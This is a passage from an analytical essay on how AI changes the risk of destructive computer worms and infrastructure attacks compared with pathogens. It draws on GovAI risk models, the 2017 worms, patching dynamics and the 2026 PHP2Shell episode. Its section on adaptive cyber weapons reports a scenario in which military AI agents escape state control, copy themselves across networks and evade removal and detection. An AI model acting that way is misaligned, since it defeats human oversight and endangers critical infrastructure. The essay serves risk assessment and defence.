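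A long blackout could kill many more. Lloyd's expected deaths to rise in its 2015 scenario as health and safety systems failed. Hurricane Ida gives a rough sense of the scale. It cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana during a late-August heat wave, many of them for over a week, and caused more than 80 deaths, some from heat exhaustion. If the loss of power caused all of those deaths, the same rate in a blackout affecting 100 million people would mean about 3,000 deaths, or about 300 if it caused one in ten.

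This calculation is crude, because the storm killed some of the victims directly and a national blackout would leave fewer unaffected places that could send help. But it suggests that the worst grid attack GovAI considered would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties and might reach the threshold of thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The death toll would still be hundreds of times smaller than the million deaths in the expert survey. To kill that many people, an attacker would have to keep water, food and medical care from a large population for far longer than a week, and no cyberattack has come close to doing that.

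### Why test scores do not translate directly into damage

In 2025, many experts thought AI models were too weak for AI-enabled cyberattacks to matter much. John Halstead told Transformer, in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that his team at GovAI favored "the more cyber-chill takes." One reason was that even very large attacks had usually cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. The other was that attacking critical infrastructure involves many different tasks, which an AI would have to carry out by itself in unfamiliar systems. He said an AI that could break into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI" (an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

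Bruce Schneier, a security expert, was also not worried yet, because early attempts to have an AI break into a network had given poor results. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, disagreed, arguing that there was no past data on a technology this new, so people might feel safer than they were.

Part of the skeptics' case was out of date within a year. Mythos completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which is close to the task that Schneier had said models did badly. Halstead also changed his emphasis. In a 2026 study of worms, he and Righetti wrote that they could not rule out that an unrestricted model at the level of Mythos would let many more people write elite exploits. They still think, in line with the 2025 argument, that attacks on critical infrastructure demand a much broader set of skills than worms do.

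A high test score shows that a model can do a task on a system that testers have prepared. For that ability to cause serious damage, an attacker has to get access to the model, want to cause destruction, find enough vulnerable targets, avoid detection, and do harm faster than victims can repair it. Halstead and Righetti complain that few published risk models connect these steps. Their own risk model separates attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the resulting damage, because a change in one need not produce an equal change in the total risk.

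They roughly estimate that about five states have the highest level of capability and that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. An AI that gave those hackers even part of a leading state's ability could multiply the number of capable attackers by thousands. But the risk would grow only with the number willing to use that ability destructively, and the experts they surveyed disagreed widely about how willing even states would be.

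A low score is equally hard to interpret, because a model that fails to complete an attack alone may still supply the one step a skilled person was missing. Counting the flaws a model finds doesn't show how much harm it could cause either. Surnow notes that not every vulnerability leads to an attack, and not every attack causes significant losses, but hackers need only one effective route to cause billions of dollars in damage.

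## Computer worms and contagious pathogens compared

A worm is the cyberattack most like an epidemic. Someone attacking a power grid has to break into each target, but every computer a worm infects can infect others, so the damage can keep growing after the attacker stops. A worm can also spread much faster than any disease. But its victims can usually recover, and until now its author has had to write any improved version, whereas a biological virus mutates on its own.

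### WannaCry and NotPetya

Many early worms traveled by email and infected a computer only when someone opened an attachment. In 2000, ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million machines by email in ten days. Halstead and Righetti found that 13 of the 17 major worms on Johansmeyer's list, which covers 1998 to 2023, had appeared by 2004, many of them probably written by lone hackers. Most clogged networks or sent spam, and only four of the 17 damaged data on the computers they infected. Then Microsoft and other companies introduced better email filters and regular security updates, and big worms became rare. The only two on the list since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017.

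Both used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. The NSA had developed it by 2012 and spied with it for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, but many users had not installed the update.

North Korean hackers released WannaCry on May 12. From each infected computer, the worm searched the local network and random internet addresses for vulnerable machines, copied itself to them, encrypted their files and displayed a ransom demand. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, with the number of infections doubling every 1.2 hours. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, then found that the code checked whether a nonsense web address existed and, if so, left the files alone. He registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most further damage. Nobody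 knows why the attackers included this kill switch. Hutchins has suggested the worm escaped before it was ready. The attackers' accounts received only about $250,000.

NotPetya, released by Russian hackers on June 27, had a narrower target. They compromised M.E.Doc, accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm spread within the networks of organizations that had the software. It could also infect patched computers, using passwords stolen from unpatched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a ruse, since paying did not let victims recover their files. Companies with offices in Ukraine carried the worm abroad, and it hit many Russian firms too. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a blackout had taken it offline.

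The damage figures for NotPetya and WannaCry are rough. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight infected companies and another $7.3 billion among businesses further down their supply chains. That comes to about $12 billion in 2026 dollars. Scaling up a Ukrainian minister's estimate of his country's losses gives only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti consider $1 billion to $4 billion credible. Even for England's National Health Service, one of its best-known victims, published estimates run from £5.9 million to £92 million.

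### How a worm could cost $100 billion

Modest changes could have made either worm far worse. WannaCry's developers could have left out the kill switch, and NotPetya's developers could have let it spread between networks as well as within them. Either group could also have used a flaw that had no patch.

In one of several estimates, Halstead and Righetti calculated that if WannaCry had kept doubling at the same rate, it would have infected all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers in about 13 more hours. At the same cost per machine, the damage would have been almost $4 trillion. They do not believe this figure, because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and defenders disconnect their systems. Costs also stop rising in proportion to infections, because a company that has shut down after losing a tenth of its computers loses much less when the rest fail.

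A Ukrainian official claimed that NotPetya destroyed 5% of his country's computers. Replacing 5% of the world's computers at $500 each would cost $25 billion, not counting lost business. In 2019, Lloyd's of London modeled a worm that spreads by email and encrypts about 30 million to 73 million computers. It estimated the losses at $85 billion to $193 billion.

Halstead and Righetti use these estimates to put the cost of the worst versions of the 2017 worms at around $100 billion. They use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today, now that security is better. The methods give results that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the $100 billion figure is an informed judgment about which methods to trust. It is still about ten times the cost of NotPetya, and reaching it would not require a new kind of weapon.

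### Why elite exploits are the bottleneck

Few attackers have had an exploit as good as EternalBlue, the kind Halstead and Righetti call elite. An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, so a worm that uses it doesn't have to wait for people to make mistakes. It gives the attacker at least an administrator's control, which is enough to destroy backups as well as files, and it works on more than ten million systems.

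In 2017, the Shadow Brokers gave away several elite exploits, and two destructive worms followed within about ten weeks, after eight years without a major worm. This was close to a natural experiment in making such exploits freely available. The NSA's analysts had reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw behind one of them, EternalBlue, and writing the exploit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that developing such an exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million, and brokers who resell them to governments pay $1 million to $7 million. If ordinary hackers could write elite exploits, supply would be large and the price would collapse.

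The same events show that building a destructive worm is hard even with the exploit in hand. Anyone could download EternalBlue, and tens of thousands of people hack for a living, yet the two destructive worms came from states. Even the North Korean team made many mistakes in its code. Somebody also built a worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the leaked tools, but gave it no destructive function and shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it. An AI that could write elite exploits would probably be good at the rest of the programming too, so this difficulty may not last long once AI can write the exploits.

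Claude Mythos has made the first obstacle easier to overcome. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 from the same flaws. It also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly on servers. That exploit meets every part of the definition except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD. These results came from expert teams with large computing budgets, so they don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do with the same model.

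### GovAI's risk model

In their July 2026 report for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti turned this reasoning into a calculation. They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimated capability, the chance that its members could build a destructive worm within a year, and willingness, the chance that at least one of them would release it. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the yearly chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any class is then

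1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Multiplying that by the damage from one worm gives the expected loss per year. The table shows their median estimates before any further improvement in AI, with capability split into two parts.

| Attacker | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
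| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State-level team of 100 | 33% | About 100% | 4% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 95% | About 100% | 3% |

Few attackers are both able to build a worm and willing to release it. With these medians, the formula gives about a 4% chance of an attack each year, nearly all of it from states. If AI made the exploit easy for individual professionals and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an attack by them would rise from almost zero to about 7% (8% × 85%), bringing the total to about 11%. At $50 billion of damage per worm, the expected loss would rise by a little over $3 billion a year.

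Halstead and Righetti ran a fuller version of this calculation, using ranges instead of single numbers. In their "Elite Exploit Uplift" scenario, an open-weight AI model with no safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Expected losses from the first major worm then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Past worms of this kind have cost about $1 billion a year on average since 2009.

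They also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, with 21 respondents in the summer of 2025 and 17 the following winter. Thirteen in each wave were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the rest were cybersecurity experts. The first wave estimated the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Under the hypothetical Elite Exploit Uplift scenario, the experts' median rose about 3.5-fold to 41%, and the superforecasters' roughly tripled to 15%. These higher estimates assume that scenario and are not the respondents' forecasts for 2026 as things stood.

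According to the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts now look conservative, though they have not studied the model's exploit writing in depth.

The survey is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Only four experts took part in the second wave, and the researchers had recruited experts partly because they were easy to reach. Some had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents thought worms would cause $10 billion to $15 billion of damage in 2026 even without better AI, which Halstead and Righetti themselves find implausible given the historical record. The survey is better evidence that people who disagree about this baseline agree on the direction of AI's effect. They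 agreed much less about motives. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any ten-person team would be willing to release a worm at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%.

Halstead and Righetti's model also treats everyone in a class as equally capable, and this simplification matters a great deal. It means the 8% for individual professionals is the chance that all of them could finish a worm once they had an exploit. If instead 8% of the 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals could do so, that would be 800 to 8,000 people, and the chance that one of them would go ahead would depend on the motives of that smaller group. Halstead and Righetti write that they should perhaps have modeled the number of attackers separately.

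The model leaves out worms that combine several weaker exploits, worms that need a victim's click and worms that rewrite themselves, all of which would add to the risk. It also leaves out any benefit to defenders, which would reduce the risk. It counts only economic losses, so it doesn't estimate deaths.

### What patching and immunity do

Worms and diseases spread similarly enough that the same mathematics can describe both. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of others that one infected person or computer infects when none of them has any protection. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) derives R₀ for worms from an epidemiological model. The researchers ran WannaCry against a vulnerable version of Windows in a virtual environment, recorded how it spread, and found that their model matched its behavior better than several classic disease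 models did.

Suppose a worm and a virus both have an R₀ of 4. If a patch or a vaccine fully protects half the population, half of the attempted infections fail, and each case leads to two more. In general, the new reproduction number is 4 × (1 − the protected share). The table tracks an outbreak that has already infected 1,000 computers or people.

| Share protected | New infections per case | What happens next |
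|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4,000 new infections, then 16,000, then 64,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000 |
| 75% | 1 | 1,000 in every round |
| 90% | 0.4 | 400, then 160, and the outbreak ends at about 1,700 in total |

An outbreak shrinks once more than 75% of people or computers are protected, so a vaccine or patch can stop it without reaching all of them. This threshold assumes that everyone is equally likely to come into contact with everyone else, but neither people nor computers mix that evenly. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and none at most of the world's companies.

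The same maths applies to worms and pathogens, but protection can reach computers faster than people. Once a software company has written a patch, it can distribute copies at almost no cost. When hackers attacked Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners had patched 80% of them within ten days of the fix's release. Patching is not always that fast. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install patches. Even so, the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time.

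Measured in doublings, a patch released ten days after a worm appears comes later in the outbreak than a vaccine released eleven months after a disease appears. At WannaCry's speed, an outbreak grows a thousandfold in 12 hours, while a disease that doubles every three days takes a month to grow as much. Ten days would therefore allow time for 200 doublings of WannaCry, and eleven months for about 110 doublings of the disease. Other things would limit either outbreak first, such as a shortage of new victims, or people staying at home or unplugging their computers. A patch does the most good when it comes out before the worm, as Microsoft's did in 2017.

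AI may shorten the time defenders have to install a patch. Attackers can study a patch to learn which flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. In one test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. It had the first one 31 minutes after the patch came out.

People who survive an infection usually gain some immunity, which slows an epidemic, but only after many have fallen ill or died. A computer restored from an old backup, by contrast, still has the flaw that the worm exploited, so the worm can infect it again until someone installs the patch.

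### Where the likeness ends

A worm can reach only computers that run the software it attacks. Microsoft knew of no WannaCry infections on Windows 10, then its newest version. Halstead and Righetti estimate that even if no computers had been patched, WannaCry could have reached only about a fifth of the world's computers. In the Lloyd's scenarios, malware that works on 97% of devices still infects fewer than 4% of computers, because each company has its own defenses. Almost nobody may be immune to a new pathogen, since human bodies differ from one another much less than computer systems do. A pathogen spreads more slowly than a worm because it needs contact between people, but it has more potential victims.

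Worms and pathogens differ most in what happens to their victims. NotPetya was about as destructive as a worm gets, but according to the same Ukrainian official, only half of the computers it wiped were beyond recovery, and their owners could buy new ones. Data can be lost permanently, and Maersk only narrowly escaped this, but the company got back in business. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 million to 100 million people, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. NotPetya did encrypt virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals, but whether patients die in such an attack depends on how long the hospitals stay down and whether patients can get care elsewhere.

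A catastrophe can be irreversible for a society or for its individual victims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* groups engineered pandemics with cyberattacks that cripple a country's infrastructure, as catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover, and reserves a separate category for harm that permanently ends or stunts civilization. By that standard, the 1918 pandemic was reversible because societies rebuilt, though it was irreversible for the people who died and their families. Societies can recover from either a worm or a pandemic, but most individual victims can recover only from the worm. A pathogen that prevented society from recovering would belong in the second category, and an ordinary worm has no obvious way to cause harm on that scale.

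Pathogens also change as they spread. Each infection produces a huge number of copies, some with mutations, and any variant that gets around people's immunity has an advantage. In a population where 80% are immune, the virus with an R₀ of 4 has a reproduction number of 0.8, so the outbreak is dying out. If a new variant halves everyone's protection, the number rises to 2.4 and the epidemic starts again. WannaCry and NotPetya could not adapt this way. Someone would have had to find another flaw and write another exploit, which has always been the hard step. Some older worms, such as Conficker in 2008, could change their code after release, but they were far from being able to discover new ways to break into computers.

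An attacker has more control over a worm than over a pathogen, but less than he may think. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was designed to do harm only when it found the right industrial equipment. WannaCry had a kill switch. NotPetya targeted Ukraine but did much of its damage elsewhere. The Ukrainian criminals behind Conficker never used it for a major attack, because it had spread so far that the whole security community was watching. A contagious pathogen has no off switch and would not stop at a border. That makes it more dangerous once released, but it also deters anyone who cares about their own side. A worm that seems controllable may tempt attackers who would never use a pathogen, so this difference in control makes a worm attack less severe but more likely.

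Defenders can fix the flaw that a worm depends on. Copies may survive for years on neglected machines, but they can't infect a computer without the flaw unless the worm has another way in, as NotPetya did with stolen passwords. Diseases are much harder to eliminate. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and eradicating it took a vaccine and a worldwide campaign.

### Cyber weapons that adapt

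Several of these differences exist because past worms were simple programs that could do only what they were programmed to do. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that AI could remove that limit if states build systems that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a system, but thought AI could already help with every stage of an attack. They thought the main things missing were a way to combine these capabilities and a reliable system for making decisions. Mythos Preview has since taken over a simulated company network from start to finish, which suggests that this gap has narrowed.

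Dubber and Lazar expect states to want such weapons. A country can coerce others by threatening to attack their electricity, fuel or water, and smaller powers without nuclear arms might like a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their government. Competition could lead them to deploy it before testing it properly.

Dubber and Lazar worry most about what would happen if the state then lost control. An agent that could copy itself might spread its parts, with spares of each, over many networks in many countries. If defenders removed some copies, the rest would make more. They think that removing the agent completely might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications, and that defenders might never be sure they had finished.

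Such an agent would resemble a pathogen in ways that WannaCry did not. Patching one flaw would no longer be enough to stop it, because it could look for another, much as a virus escapes immunity by mutating. The agent's search would be deliberate, though, while mutation is random. Its makers might also have no kill switch that still worked. An escape during testing would be an accident rather than misuse, though the damage might be the same as in a deliberate attack.

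One of three objections that Dubber and Lazar answer is that AI agents are too brittle to work for long without supervision. They reply that computer networks are more orderly than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage without adapting at all. The reply is only partly convincing, because registering one web address was enough to stop most of WannaCry's damage, and an agent that has to survive for months has many more chances to make a fatal mistake.

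Another objection is that a large AI model would be too conspicuous to hide. Dubber and Lazar respond by pointing to thefts in which intruders copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies before anyone noticed. But a theft can be over quickly, while an agent has to keep running and would use a lot of computing power that somebody is paying for. Dubber and Lazar accept that spreading a model over distant machines would make it slow and harder to hide, but they call these engineering problems that a well-funded state might solve in a few years. Halstead and Righetti add that modern security software watches for machines that suddenly start scanning a network or sending large numbers of messages, which is a reason to doubt fast-spreading worms in general.

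The last objection is that governments could agree to ban these weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state cannot prove what exploits it has without making them useless. The code can also leak, as some of the NSA's did.

If they are right, adaptive agents would weaken the differences in variation, control and elimination, but would do much less to narrow the difference in lethality. An agent that nobody could remove would still have to disable something like a power station or water plant to kill people, and operators can run many of these by hand if they have prepared. Dubber and Lazar recommend preparing for manual operation, separating critical networks and keeping paper copies of essential records. These measures would work even with the agent still at large, because it cannot infect manual controls.

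## Whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers

An AI model that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the company that wrote the software. If defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, hacking ability could increase greatly without an equally large increase in damage.

Defenders will probably have the advantage in cybersecurity in the long run, but during the transition attackers can write exploits faster than people install fixes. In 2026 defenders found and fixed far more flaws than ever before but fell behind on many others. The mass attack that many of them feared in October did not happen. Biological defense is slower at almost every step, so a head start of a few months helps much less there.

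### Fixing a flaw and using one

A defender who finds a flaw can remove it for everyone, but first somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else and release it. Then every owner has to install it. An attacker needs one working exploit and one system whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

Suppose a company has 200 servers, each with an independent 99% chance of being up to date. The chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so even good patching won't keep out a determined intruder, who needs only one hole. Patching helps much more against a worm, or against a criminal who attacks thousands of organizations at once. These attackers need many unpatched systems to cause a catastrophe, and few remain when 99% are patched.

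Halstead and Righetti list the factors that determine the risk from worms and judge which side AI helps with each.

| Factor | Who gains from AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can search |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can attack sooner after finding a flaw |
| Writing patches | Defenders | They can release a fix sooner |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to about three months | Installation depends more on policy than on AI |
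| Checking software before release | Defenders, in the longer term | Users never receive the flaw |
| Learning from major attacks | Defenders, in the longer term | Earlier worms pushed companies to improve security |

How much defenders gain relative to attackers depends heavily on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its maker finds and fixes 80 while an attacker finds 20. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left with about four usable flaws. If both sides use similar models that find the same flaws, the attacker may have none, and if the searches turn up different flaws, the attacker could keep all 20. Halstead and Righetti see reasons for either result, since automation may make searches more alike but people use different models and prompt them differently.

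Halstead and Righetti expect stronger models to raise the risk from worms for two weeks to three months, because AI speeds up every step of patching except installation. They think owners now install 90% of patches for widely used software within that time. Defenders would start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as new software that AI has checked replaces the old. Apple and Google, for example, release a new operating system about once a year. Beyond that, they call the effect ambiguous, since it depends on how much new software people write and whether models keep finding flaws in it.

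In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) also expected attackers to gain more in the short term, but thought a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. They found that defenders were using AI to detect threats but had not widely adopted it for sorting and repairing flaws.

### Schneier in 2025 and 2026

Security expert Bruce Schneier, who was not yet worried in 2025, argued in an interview with Transformer that year that defenders would benefit in the long run. Attackers and defenders can both find vulnerabilities, he said, but "when the defender finds them, they fix it." He imagined that over ten years, programmers' standard tools would come to include AI that finds flaws, so that companies could fix them before selling the product. He called the period before then "kind of scary."

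*Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) argues that AI has separated the ability to do harm from the skill it used to require. People can now get that ability from a model without the years of training in which they would usually absorb a profession's ethics. Schneier thinks that asking AI companies to report malicious users would delay the problem by "a few months at best," because nobody would report people who run models on their own computers.

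He goes too far when he writes that smaller open models are already as good as the best closed ones, since they are several months behind in tests, but his argument depends only on their catching up soon. He still wants defenders to use AI, and expects an enormous benefit from models that find and fix flaws automatically. Between 2025 and 2026, his emphasis shifted from how the contest between attackers and defenders would end to how many more people could do damage before then.

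### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of vulnerabilities exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%.

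That steady share is less reassuring than it sounds, because it implies about 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. If defenders were only finding flaws that nobody would have used, the share should have fallen. But a flaw used against one victim counts the same as a flaw used against thousands, so these figures don't show that damage doubled. Attackers have also had little time to use the newest flaws, so the figure for 2026 may still rise.

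Large companies have shown they can fix software flaws in bulk. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Its customers still have to install the updates to be protected.

Progress is much slower elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger doesn't yet show. Still, an attacker with a similar model might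 independently find any flaw that remains unfixed.

Halstead and Righetti judge that AI helps defenders write patches, but this may hold better for Microsoft than for a small open-source project, where a few people have to check every report and proposed fix. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that patching systems often can't keep up with the reports they already receive. The think tank wants governments to put more effort into repair and resilience, and less into restricting access to models. It notes that the Trump administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

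### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders faced the kind of race that Halstead and Righetti describe. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. The two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

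Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language. Over the following months, the biggest web hosts received fixes in secret, so that much of the internet would be safe before the public release on October 21.

Some attackers still began before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The alarm itself also disrupted services. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and banks in Japan went offline. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’,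 BSI says*.

Proof that the attack could work came within days. On October 24, decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, recorded intruders launching 35 command shells. Karimi warned, however, that his setup favored the attack. Two days later CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws, but it named no victims. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) also reports a claim by Dream, an Israeli security company, that attackers had taken over 25 servers, including some linked to the US government.

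SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws as of October 26, and noted that Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement tying an attack on a European government agency to them. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the security company's sensors by October 28 and confirmed two successes, both from one address. Those numbers don't give a success rate for the whole internet, because many of the attempts may have hit sensors that weren't vulnerable.

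Whittaker credits the secret distribution of fixes, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck may have been temporary. The security company Trail of Bits had a private exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked against ordinary server configurations. On November 23, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same attack route.

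By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a mass attack can't answer that, since the precautions may have prevented one. It was also early to judge, because WannaCry appeared about two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and the PHP fixes were only six weeks old. The episode is good evidence that coordinated defense can work when researchers find a flaw first, but weaker evidence about what happens when attackers find it first.

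### How long defenders have

Defenders' lead depends partly on how soon anyone can download a model as capable as the best restricted ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that downloadable models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Stimson Center quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine months for models in general. The table applies each estimate to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7.

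| Estimate | Lag | When an open model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| Lambert, quoted by the Stimson Center | 6–9 months | October 2026 to January 2027 |

These dates are rough. The estimates describe typical models, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier trend, so matching it could take longer. Similar test scores also don't guarantee similar results against real targets.

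A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability. The AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber capability meanwhile fell from eight months to 4.7. At the midpoint of each range, the lag was eight months in 2025, which made closed models about twice as capable as open ones. It is now five and a half months, which at the faster pace makes them about 2.25 times as capable. Open models may have improved about as fast as closed ones without narrowing the gap in capability. But the shorter lag still leaves defenders fewer months to finish their work.

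Open models can already make the delay between a fix and its installation more dangerous. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and the exploits needed a click from the victim, so they would not suit a fast-spreading worm. But the experiment suggests that publishing a fix well before shipping it has become risky. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones.

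Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about giving defenders a head start. In one scenario, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of bug hunters would get an unrestricted model four months before anyone could download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, compared with releasing the model openly at once, but estimates of the reduction varied widely. Many respondents doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and may struggle to decide what to fix first. Some argued that the eventual release would cancel most of the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model indefinitely.

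A timetable shows why they could disagree. If a company takes two months to find a flaw and test a fix, and its customers take three more to install it on 90% of their systems, the whole process takes five months. That is too long for a four-month head start but short enough for a lag of six or seven months. The remaining 10% of systems would still be exposed, and software whose maintainers never write a fix would not benefit from any delay.

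By December, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for eight months, twice as long as in the survey's scenario, yet most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger had no recorded fix. More time alone will not solve a shortage of people to do the repairs. Still, a half-year delay is valuable to anyone who uses it to fix important software. Uren (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which concludes from the progress of open models that arguing over access is pointless.

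### Why biological defense takes longer

Schneier wants defenders to use AI against every danger that AI increases, not only hacking. In biology, AI could help scientists design vaccines and drugs and notice unusual patterns of illness sooner. But designing a vaccine or drug is a small part of the time needed to protect people. Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. An AI that produced the design instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months, because trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest.

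A few weeks' lead may be enough to patch important software, but in that time a vaccine maker would have only some promising designs and would not have vaccinated anyone. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore argue that the United States must build defenses before a dangerous biological model exists, including synthesis screening, surveillance for new pathogens and stockpiles of protective equipment. They warn that if the government relied only on approving models before release, it would have to hold models back for long periods while those defenses caught up.

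There is nevertheless a good case that AI could favor biological defense. Vaccine researchers can work openly, with large laboratories, public money and the help of regulators, while an attacker, even with AI, has to do the physical work in secret. An attacker may also have to buy DNA from a fairly small number of suppliers, which gives defenders a chance to intervene that has no close equivalent in software. Some defenses, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, work against many pathogens, including new ones.

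Imperfect defenses can be enough to stop an outbreak because their effects multiply. In the earlier example, each infected person passes the virus to four others. If cleaner air halved transmission and masks halved what remained, each case would lead to 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 new case, and the outbreak would stop growing. Faster detection and isolation could then make it shrink. Enough partial protection can therefore work even if perfect resilience to pathogens is nearly impossible, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins say.

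But somebody has to pay for these measures and install them before an attack. Halstead and Righetti think AI helps cyber defenders least with installation. That step takes up most of the time in biology, where defenders can't copy air filters or trained nurses the way a company copies a software patch.

Faster vaccines would help, but even an ambitious target would leave the world without one for about three months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In that time, a disease whose cases doubled every three days could in principle grow about ten-billion-fold, so other measures would have to slow its spread until then. AI may well improve those measures too, but a government that waits for an outbreak before buying the necessary supplies will be competing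 with every other country for them.

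## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

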